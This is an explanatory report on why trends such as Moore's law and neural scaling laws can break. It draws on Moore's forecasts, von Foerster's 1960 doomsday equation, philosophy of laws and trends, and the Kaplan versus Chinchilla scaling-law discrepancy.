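# Why trends in computing and AI progress can break, and what that means for forecasts

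## What is an effective law of computing progress?

Several measures of computing have grown at a nearly steady rate for decades. The best known is how many transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, manufacturers can fit on one chip. That number has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. People who forecast artificial intelligence use similar patterns, such as the growth in computing used to train AI models. They usually extrapolate, which means they fit a line to past data and extend it into the future.

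Extrapolation has a good reputation in computing, largely because of Moore's law. But a line fitted to past growth doesn't show when that growth will speed up, slow down or stop. Gordon Moore himself revised his 1965 forecast ten years later.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of a handful of firms making integrated circuits, in which all the transistors, resistors and other components sit on a single piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), a four-page trade magazine article, begins with the cost per component. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and the same package. But every extra component also raises the chance that the finished chip won't work, so past some point the cost per component rises again.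 In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

Moore observed that this cheapest size had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year" and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 components by 1975.

Moore based his forecast on little evidence. His plot had five points, the first for Fairchild's original planar transistor of 1959, according to chip-printing specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Fairchild was about to release a chip with roughly 64 components, and doubling that number every year for ten years gives Moore's forecast of 65,536.

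Moore did check whether such a chip was possible. He worked out that, with the tolerances engineers already had, 65,000 components would take up about a quarter of a square inch. He also argued that a flat chip could shed its heat, and that no fundamental obstacle prevented manufacturers from getting nearly every device to work. But these arguments didn't establish how fast the industry would get there, and for that he had little evidence besides his five data points.

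Moore's forecast was still close. By 1975 Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components. That was nine doublings, one fewer than he had forecast.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then broke the growth down by source. Yearly doubling from 1959 to 1975 meant sixteen doublings, or a rise of about 65,000-fold. Bigger chips accounted for a factor of 20 (a little over four doublings) and finer lines on the chip for a factor of 32 (five doublings), or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 (nearly seven doublings) to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly engineers' skill in squeezing out the unused space between components.

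Moore expected the first two, larger area and finer lines, to continue. He thought cleverness could contribute only one more factor of four, because the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left to remove. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen over the next few years, from one year to about two by the end of the decade. His own figures roughly support this, since area and finer lines alone had produced just over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years.

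There is an odd footnote to the revision. The memory design that persuaded Moore, the charge-coupled device, proved too prone to errors and Intel dropped it. Yet according to Mack's IEEE Spectrum article, microprocessors have doubled their component counts about every two years since the early 1970s, while memory chips went faster, at about 18 months. The number came out right for processors even though the product behind the argument failed, so it's hard to say how much of the success belongs to the reasoning. (The "18 months" that people often attach to Moore's law has another origin: Moore's colleague David House gave it as the doubling time for chip performance.)

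### Doubling times and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and its doubling time is T, then after a time t it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into log N = log N₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. This is why charts of computing progress nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal steps upwards multiply the quantity by the same factor. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. The logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small, because a forecast that is ten times too high sits only one gridline above the actual value, whether that value is a hundred or a hundred million.

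Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth factors. With T in months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/T).

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41× | 5.7× |
| 1 year | 2× | 32× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | about 380× |
| 4 months | 8× | about 33,000× |

Analysts have reported doubling times of both seven months and four months for the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. After five years, forecasts based on these two figures differ by a factor of more than 80.

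Growth that runs into a limit usually gets a different model, the S-curve. The commonest version is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the time when the quantity N reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any time is r × (1 − N/K), so the quantity grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when it is at 10%. In noisy data, that 10% slowdown is very hard to tell from no slowdown at all. A forecaster could therefore fit a straight line to the data very well on a log scale when the quantity has only a little over three doublings left.

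*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, lists the logistic and the Gompertz as the two S-curves that forecasters use most. A Gompertz curve has no initial exponential phase, because its growth rate shrinks by a constant percentage per year from the start. It is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling, while the logistic is steepest at half. So a forecaster who chooses between them is making an assumption about how early a slowdown should appear.

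### Other trends in computing and AI

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but few people want more components for their own sake. For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, in line with a scaling rule that Robert Dennard and his team at IBM set out in 1974. Users got faster chips without more heat until the rule failed in the 2000s. A related measure is energy efficiency, the number of computations a machine performs per joule. Jonathan Koomey collected figures for computers built between 1946 and 2009 and found that their efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years, a pattern now called Koomey's law.

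Another measure is price, or how much computing a dollar buys. Steadily falling costs are common outside computing too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied a generalised version of Moore's law to 53 technologies, in which costs tend to fall exponentially at a different rate for each technology. They modelled each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it has an average rate of decline plus shocks that push it off course. Under this model, some deviation from the trend is normal and needs no special explanation.

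In AI, the basic hardware quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. It depends on how fast the chips are, how many the developer can pay for, and how long the developer runs them, so both engineering problems and budget decisions can change the trend.

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* similarly describes scaling laws as relations between a model's performance and its inputs. Unlike Moore's law, these laws don't include time. They give the expected error for a given amount of compute, so predicting the error in 2030 requires forecasting the compute first. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, notes that scaling laws make progress predictable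 despite diminishing returns, where each equal step of improvement takes more compute than the last.

The time horizon measures what AI systems can do by the length of the tasks they complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It is the task length at which a system succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. A system with a one-hour time horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the time horizon across successive models.

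### Effective laws and breaks

This report calls all of these regularities "effective laws", a term adapted from physics that is not established in forecasting. An effective law fits the record of a technology's progress, but it does not follow from known fundamental laws and does not specify the limits within which it holds.

In physics, an effective theory allows accurate calculations within a restricted domain while ignoring everything outside it. *When effective theories predict* (Wells, 2011) gives the example of a football. Uranus's pull on the ball is only about 3 parts in 10¹⁴ of the Earth's, so it can be ignored when calculating where the ball will land. Moore's 1965 trend line was somewhat similar. It left out the chemistry of silicon, the optics of printing and the finances of chipmakers, but was still accurate to within a factor of two over a decade.

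The resemblance is limited. A physicist can calculate how little Uranus matters and when it would start to matter. *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2023) argues that every effective field theory comes with a "built-in specification of its domain of applicability". This is also called the domain of validity, the range of conditions within which a law holds to a stated accuracy. The formula for exponential growth doesn't specify such a range, and one can use it to calculate a value for 2100 as easily as one for next year. When Moore named a period of ten years in 1965, he relied on his judgement of the industry, and another engineer could have drawn the same line and said five years or thirty.

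Similar ideas appear under other names. *Non-causal models*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, groups Moore's law with more ambitious schemes such as Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and recommends such models when the underlying causes are uncertain or contentious. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) is more critical of the empirical laws of computing, including Moore's law, and says they "only capture ongoing scaling and will break down in the future". That is probably right, but it is of little use to forecasters without a date for the breakdown.

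A break is a lasting change in a trend's rate, so a bad year that later years make up for doesn't count. In 1975, Moore predicted a break from doubling every year to doubling every two years. A complete stop is also a break, and so is an acceleration. If the doubling time of some AI measure falls from seven months to four and stays there, the old trend no longer holds. A break can also be gradual, with no identifiable year in which the old trend ended. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, describes the end of Moore's law as a wall that is soft at first and gets harder, and proposes a revised law under which growth stays high while its speed gradually declines, perhaps for another twenty years.

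Missing a break in a trend can make a forecast wrong by a large factor. Suppose a forecaster expects ten doublings and only five occur. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024 and five multiply it by 32, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 32. If fifteen occur, it is too low by the same factor.

Moore's revision happens to fit these numbers exactly. A planner in 1975 who started from about 65,000 components and assumed the number would keep doubling every year would have expected about 67 million by 1985. Doubling every two years gives about 2 million, close to Moore's own forecast of "several million". The planner would have had time to notice the mistake, because five doublings took the industry ten years. With a doubling time of four months, a forecast of ten doublings covers only three years and four months, which leaves less time to notice a mistake.

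## How does such a law differ from a law of physics?

Like Moore's law, some laws of physics are only approximately true. Newton's mechanics gives slightly wrong answers for everything that moves, but engineers still rely on it. An important difference from Moore's law is that physicists can calculate how large the errors in Newton's mechanics are.

### How large is the error?

In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². Einstein's special relativity gives a different formula. For speeds well below the speed of light, c, it comes to

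E = ½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + smaller terms)

The term ¾(v/c)² is approximately the fractional error in Newton's answer. At a tenth of the speed of light, (v/c)² is 0.01, so Newton's answer is about 0.75% too low. For a satellite in low orbit, moving at about 8 kilometres per second, the error is roughly 5 parts in 10 billion. An engineer who can accept an error of 1% can use Newton's formula up to about 11.5% of the speed of light. That range is the formula's domain of validity at 1% accuracy.

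Effective theories in particle physics work similarly, but an energy called the cutoff takes the place of the speed of light. Enrico Fermi's theory of the 1930s treats radioactive beta decay as four particles meeting at a single point, when a heavy particle, the W boson, actually carries the force between them. Creating a W boson takes about 80 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy), so the difference is small for processes at a much lower energy E, where the theory's error is roughly (E/80 GeV)². The decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, releases about 0.1 GeV, which makes the error one or two parts in a million. At several hundred GeV, Fermi's theory gives probabilities above 100%, so long before physicists found the W boson in 1983, they could tell from the theory itself that it had to fail somewhere below that energy.

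Moore's law has no such error term. Engineers tried to estimate its limit separately, by asking how small a transistor could get, and they were often too pessimistic. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on The Technium by former *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, recounts that IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that Moore's law would last ten more years, and predicted the same in 1988. Moore himself expected it to end at a feature size of 250 nanometres, which the industry passed in 1997. Even a fairly good estimate of the ceiling leaves it uncertain when the trend will reach it. An error of a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or more than six years at Moore's two-year pace.

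Physicists haven't always had an error term either. In 1850 nobody knew that Newton's formula would fail near the speed of light, so nobody could have calculated its limits. But people mostly applied it to things like cannonballs and steam engines, at speeds where it had already worked many times. A forecaster who extends a trend doesn't have this protection, because the forecast is always for a period the data doesn't cover.

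### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper made a related distinction between laws and trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which argues against the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. For Popper, a universal law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, but not whether they hold. A trend is something that has happened at a particular time and place, and it continues only while the conditions behind it last.

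Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes an example from Popper in which every thread of a certain structure breaks under any weight above one pound. To predict that a particular thread will break, we also need to know that it has that structure and that someone has hung two pounds on it. Popper calls these facts the initial conditions.

His example can be extended to show what a trend is. If someone hangs two pounds on a new thread every morning, the number of broken threads grows at a steady rate, and a forecaster could plot it as a straight line. That trend will end when the person runs out of thread, buys a stronger kind or loses interest, but the law about threads will still be true.

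Popper accepted some forecasts from trends. If we can explain a trend by laws and conditions, we can predict that it will last as long as the conditions do. He complained that people who believe in laws of history fail to imagine the conditions changing. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, gives a reason why even a careful forecaster will struggle with this. We may know some of the conditions that a trend depends on, but we can't be certain that we know them all, so we can't tell how long the trend will last.

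Popper's example of a trend was population growth, which he thought could persist for hundreds or thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years after his book appeared, three researchers at the University of Illinois published a forecast that tested this idea.

### The population equation of 1960

The physicist Heinz von Foerster published the forecast with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot in *Science* in November 1960. Its title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) recounts that the human population was to "approach infinity" on that day.

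Biologists often describe populations with a logistic curve, because individuals compete for food and space as their numbers rise. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that humans might be an exception. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at overcoming the limits of its environment and grow faster still. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N, which leads to

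N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. K was 179 billion, k was 0.99, and t₀ was 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. Because k is close to 1, the population in the formula roughly doubles each time the number of years left until t₀ halves, and at t₀ the formula divides by zero.

The equation fitted the record well, with a typical deviation of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. The predicted date also seemed to be getting more precise. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) made clear that von Foerster didn't expect a literally infinite population. He used the equation partly to get attention.

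The margin of 5.5 years measures how uncertain the date is if the equation keeps holding. It leaves out the chance that the equation stops holding, so it is not a domain of validity. The date may also have been less certain than the margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the constants, points out that a doomsday around 2100 with k at 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

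The growth rate stopped rising very soon after the paper was published. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) puts the peak at 2.3% a year in 1963. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Growth Rates* attributes the earlier rise to falling mortality, and the decline afterwards to later marriage and wider use of contraception. A very old trend had changed direction within a few years because its conditions changed, as Popper had described.

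But the forecast of the population itself took much longer to fail. The World Bank figures in FRED's *Population Growth for World* show growth of 2.12% in 1963 and 2.08% in 1970, when the doomsday formula predicted only about 1.7%. The table compares the formula's predictions with the years when the population reached 2, 5 and 8 billion, according to Our World in Data.

| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population |
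|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | about 40 billion | 8 billion |

In 1987, 24 years after the growth rate peaked, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the population began to fall behind the equation around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. By either account, the equation's forecasts became too high only about thirty years after the growth rate peaked. In the 1970s and 1980s the equation was more accurate than most demographers, according to MacEachern's comments in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse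 prediction did not come true* (2026).

After that it failed quickly. For 2023 the equation gives annual growth of more than 25%, but actual growth was 0.9%. A month before the predicted doomsday, DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion.

### What happens if someone intervenes?

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed a test that doesn't require waiting for a trend to end. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he asks whether a relation would still hold if someone deliberately changed one of its variables. He calls such a change an intervention if it can affect the outcome only through that variable, and he calls a relation invariant if it still holds under at least some interventions.

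A falling barometer, for example, often comes before a storm. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, no storm follows, so the relation between needle and storm isn't invariant. The relation between a spring's stretch and its pull is invariant, because stretching the spring twice as far makes it pull back twice as hard, whoever does the stretching and for whatever reason. This stops being true if you stretch the spring too far, but under Woodward's test a relation can be invariant over a limited range. That makes the test useful for approximate laws.

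Moore's law relates the number of components on a chip to the date, but we can't change the date while holding everything else fixed to see whether chips improve. The date stands in for all the research, investment and new machinery that people add over time. The same is true of any trend plotted against time, including the growth of AI time horizons.

Laws of physics also contain time. The number of atoms left in a radioactive sample is N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/T), which is the formula for exponential growth with a minus sign. Here t is the time since measurement began, regardless of the calendar date. A laboratory can prepare a fresh sample on any day, cut it in half or heat it, and the half-life T stays practically the same. Moore's law describes a single run of history that began in 1959, and nobody can repeat that run with half as many engineers.

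People can change the circumstances around a trend, and Kelly's essay gives two examples. For about 35 years, IBM raised the density of its hard disks by roughly 25% a year, a pace that kept its profits high. Then smaller competitors began to improve faster, and in 1990 IBM set a target of 60% a year. By the late 1990s the rate was above 100%. In telecommunications, the network engineer Larry Roberts found that the cost of carrying data halved every 79 months until American deregulation around 1993, and every 12 months afterwards.

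Neither case isolates the effect of a single intervention, because IBM was reacting to rivals who had already sped up, and deregulation coincided with a new technique for sending more data through optical fibre. Still, extending the old trend in either industry would have produced a badly wrong forecast, even though no law of physics had changed.

Relations between an outcome and an input do better on Woodward's test. Moore's 1965 cost curve is one example, because a manufacturer can choose how many components to put on a chip. Neural scaling laws also have inputs that a developer can set.

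### Can people decide to keep a trend going?

Publishing a trend can affect the people whose work produces it, whereas publishing a planet's orbit doesn't change the orbit. Von Foerster and his co-authors were counting on that influence when they proposed that people cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They clearly thought people could end the trend. SciTechDaily reports that the birth rate is now slightly below that target, though it would be hard to show that the paper had much to do with the decline.

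Chipmakers have mostly wanted to keep their trend going. Moore said that once the industry saw it was introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, companies moved to every two years to get ahead of competitors. "We changed the slope", he said. Carver Mead, who gave Moore's law its name, said the law was about human belief and was "not a law of physics".

The historian David Brock likens Moore's law to a law passed by Congress, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody. Making a chip takes many steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. A change to one step affects the others, so companies have to plan it years ahead, often without knowing exactly what everyone else is doing. A shared target solves much of this problem, and the industry wrote Moore's law into its official roadmaps.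 In Brock's view, the leading institutions "legislated" the trend because it was useful to them. It would stop if, for example, the market for microprocessors disappeared and nobody had a reason to invest.

Kelly disagrees. He thinks that Moore's law comes from the materials themselves and the advantages of making things smaller, and he has several arguments for this:

- Some trends began before anyone could have aimed for them. The density of magnetic storage started growing exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article, and Ray Kurzweil traced the growth in calculations per dollar back to 1900, through five different technologies.
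- Wanting a trend isn't enough. Investors would have loved batteries and solar panels to improve as fast as chips, and they didn't.
- Trends in the same industry have different slopes. Kelly gives a doubling time of 21 months for processors and 16 months for memory, although both had the same kind of investors and engineers behind them.

The first argument is the best of the three, because a target can't explain progress that came before it, though ordinary competition might. The second looks weak now, because solar panels have become exponentially cheaper for decades, though more slowly than chips. The third shows that something besides shared expectations affects the pace, but that could be demand, ease of design or the materials.

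Kelly writes that Moore's law is inevitable "in its progression", but he also concedes that "its slope is not", because the slope depends on money and regulation. Knowing that chips will improve is of little help to a forecaster without the doubling time, and Kelly and Brock nearly agree that the doubling time is not inevitable.

They still disagree about how a trend could end. Kelly argues that even if everyone announced the end of Moore's law, a single maverick could push ahead and restart the race. Intel's history offers him some support. In the mid-1980s the company decided not to spend $400 million on factories for its next memory chip and left that market, but memory kept improving because other manufacturers could still afford to carry on. If a new generation costs more than any company expects to earn back, no company will push ahead.

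Decisions also have less power to extend a trend than to stop one, because an industry can abandon a target whenever it likes but can reach one only if the physics and the costs allow it. In 1975 Moore extrapolated the diameter of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and got nearly two metres by 2000. He did it to show how ridiculous such extrapolations could be, and the industry in fact reached 300 millimetres.

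### Has Moore's law always meant the same thing?

Kelly and Brock assume there is one regular trend to explain. Tuomi denies this in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. He argues that Moore's law never accurately described the industry, and that it seemed to hold because people kept changing what it meant and choosing data to match.

The meaning of Moore's law has changed. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chips available. In 1979 he treated the trend line as an upper limit, and most of the Intel chips on his chart were below it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Later writers applied an 18-month doubling time to the number of transistors, then to processing power, and then to the price of computing.

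Tuomi checked the claim about transistors against Intel's processors. The first, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have produced nearly 1.5 billion, about 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million, which is much closer. Growth between those two processors was uneven, and Tuomi found doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after that and 54 months for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

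His figures don't quite support the claim that Moore's law was never valid. Over the 29 years, they give a doubling every 24 or 25 months, very close to what Moore said in 1975. But some of that growth came from a change in what was on the chip. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later a new version with 19 million. A chart of transistor counts would show well over a doubling within a few months, mostly because Intel had moved memory from separate chips onto the processor chip.

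Physicists have also adjusted laws to save them. Around 1930, some energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, and Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying it away. His suggestion was more than an excuse because it led to predictions that others could check, and in 1956 experimenters detected the particle, the neutrino. The 18-month version of Moore's law was far easier to check, but few people did so. Tuomi cites an article in *Physics Today* with a graph that showed a doubling time of about 26 months, although the caption gave the equivalent of 18 months.

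Even with a fixed definition, someone has to decide how to date a chip. According to Tuomi, one could date the 16-kilobit memory chip to 1976, when it became available, or to about 1983, based on the number shipped. At one doubling every two years, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of 11.

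## Are neural scaling laws closer to laws of physics?

By Woodward's test, a neural scaling law is more like Hooke's law for springs than like Moore's law, because developers can set its inputs. Anyone with enough chips can train a model twice as large and compare its error with the prediction.

In 2020 and 2022, two teams fitted scaling laws to similar models and came to very different conclusions about how large a model should be. One team's law fitted its data well but was still a poor guide for developers choosing a model size.

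### The formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable.

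Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss at the end of training with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the loss of an ideal model, which should equal the unpredictability of the text itself.
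- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, even with perfect training.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that, like E, come from fitting the formula to experiments.

If a developer doubles N and leaves D alone, only the middle term shrinks. Making a model larger without adding data therefore helps less and less, as does adding data to a model of fixed size.

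To fit the formula, researchers train many fairly small models with different combinations of N and D and record each model's final loss. A computer then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to those losses. Because a search can get stuck on a mediocre fit, Hoffmann's team started it from many points. They also used a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers. Researchers can then predict the loss of a much larger model by putting its N and D into the formula.

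The same formula shows how to spend a fixed budget. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so with C fixed, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The lowest loss under this constraint comes from

N ∝ C^(b/(a + b))

If a and b are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. If b is larger than a, the part of the loss caused by limited data shrinks faster, so more of any extra compute should go into parameters.

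### How large should a model be?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had already answered this question in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using somewhat different formulas. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, so it formed a straight line when plotted against each of them on logarithmic axes. Some of these lines covered more than seven orders of magnitude. They were shallow, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5%.

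From these fits, Kaplan's team concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. Parameters grow faster even though, in the same fits, the loss fell faster with data than with parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models are more sample-efficient, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

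Developers mostly used their extra compute to make models larger. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By early 2022 the largest model of this type had 530 billion parameters, but its developers had trained it on only 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best size in three ways. First they took the lowest loss any model had reached at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied model size within each, which gave a U-shaped curve for each budget with the best size at the bottom. Finally they fitted the formula above. The three methods gave exponents for parameters of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively.

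The difference between 0.73 and 0.50 matters a lot to a developer with 100 times as much compute as before:

| | Exponent for parameters | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29× | 3.5× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 10× | 10× |

DeepMind tested the new estimates against its model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the estimates, the best model for the same compute had only 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used that much compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam-like questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had on average expected the best score to be 63.4% in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

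Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two comparable runs at that scale, so the experiment didn't determine the exponent precisely. But it did show that following the earlier advice wasted compute.

### Why the two exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the discrepancy on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, which helps reduce the loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models, so the loss measured partway through a long run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on little data look worse than it was, especially at some budgets.

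Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the difference between the two laws mainly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model has a table of embeddings, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out because doing so produced "significantly cleaner scaling laws". When they counted the embedding parameters, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as the number of parameters, but nearly all the models fell on one line when they didn't.

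Embeddings account for most of the parameters in a very small model but only a small part of them in a large one. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of counting parameters for 16 models. The smallest has about 5.2 million parameters, but only 0.33 million by Kaplan's method, which is 93.5% too low. The largest has 902 million, or 826 million by Kaplan's method, which is 8.4% too low. The largest model therefore has 174 times as many parameters as the smallest, but about 2,500 times as many by Kaplan's count.

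A rough calculation shows how this changes the exponent. Suppose parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so that tokens also increase by a factor of 174. By Kaplan's count, compute then appears to grow by a factor of 2,500 × 174, or about 430,000. Raising 430,000 to the power 0.60 gives about 2,500, so the exponent appears to be 0.60, although the true exponent in this example is 0.50. For the eight smallest models alone, the same calculation gives 0.66. Many of Kaplan's runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, where the distortion is large.

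Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using Kaplan's way of counting and small models, and got exponents close to Kaplan's. Porian's team found more than one cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team also pointed to how long the learning rate took to warm up at the start of training, and to settings that needed different tuning at different scales. These explanations are compatible because all of these factors affect small models most.

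Kaplan's exponent therefore depended partly on what the team chose to count and how it trained its models. This could not be detected from the quality of the fit, and one of the choices that made the exponent wrong also made the line look straighter.

Hoffmann's exponent is also uncertain. The team's first method gave an uncertainty range of 0.488 to 0.502, and its third gave 0.454 to 0.455. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be too narrow. The team also saw that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute, so 0.50 may still be too high for very large models. With an exponent of 0.46, 100 times the compute would call for about 8 times the parameters instead of 10.

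### Which models does the law describe?

Unlike a spring's pull, a model's loss depends on the skill of the person running the experiment. Before training, a developer has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and a poor choice can ruin the result.

Lourie and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they couldn't see any scaling law. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. A law was clearly visible with 64, but it became accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

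So the law describes the best model that a thorough search can find at each size. A developer who doubles the parameters and changes nothing else may not get the predicted loss. This limits how well scaling laws pass Woodward's test, because the relation holds only if the developer also retunes the model after changing its size.

The same team tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. They see this robustness as good news, but it also means that a good fit doesn't show which count is right.

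The constants in scaling laws also differ from those in physics. The speed of light is the same in every laboratory, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants depend on the model's vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. They wrote that the precise values of these constants have no fundamental meaning.

### Do scaling laws have a known domain of validity?

Kaplan's team compared its results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without any detail about its molecules. Physicists can derive that law from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave. The derivation assumes that the molecules take up no space and don't attract each other, so physicists know the law will fail when a gas is dense or close to condensing.

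Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar theory of neural networks, partly because it could explain the limits of scaling laws. They mentioned the idea that the exponent may be very roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. Suppose a model makes predictions by comparing new cases with the nearest examples in its training data. If the examples differ in only one feature, doubling their number halves the gaps between them, but if they differ in ten, halving the gaps takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many examples. An error proportional to the gap then falls as D^(−1/10), where D is the number of examples. That exponent is close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for data.

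This would explain why the loss falls as a power of the data and why the exponent is so small. But ten features seems very few for all the text on the web, and the argument gives no size at which the law should stop working. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that slopes can differ between experiments, and therefore treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model rather than as a universal theorem".

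Kaplan's team found one limit by comparing its own formulas, much as physicists could tell that Fermi's theory of beta decay had to fail at high energies. Under the training method the team recommended, the amount of data grew very slowly with compute. With so little data, the loss could fall only as about C^(−0.03), where C is compute. But the law for compute predicted that it would fall as C^(−0.05), so with enough compute the predicted loss would be lower than the data allowed.

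The two lines crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 operations, though the team warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. At least one of the laws had to fail by that point. In 2020 the team thought the crossing was still many orders of magnitude away. Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, used 5.8 × 10^23 operations, about two thirds of the estimate.

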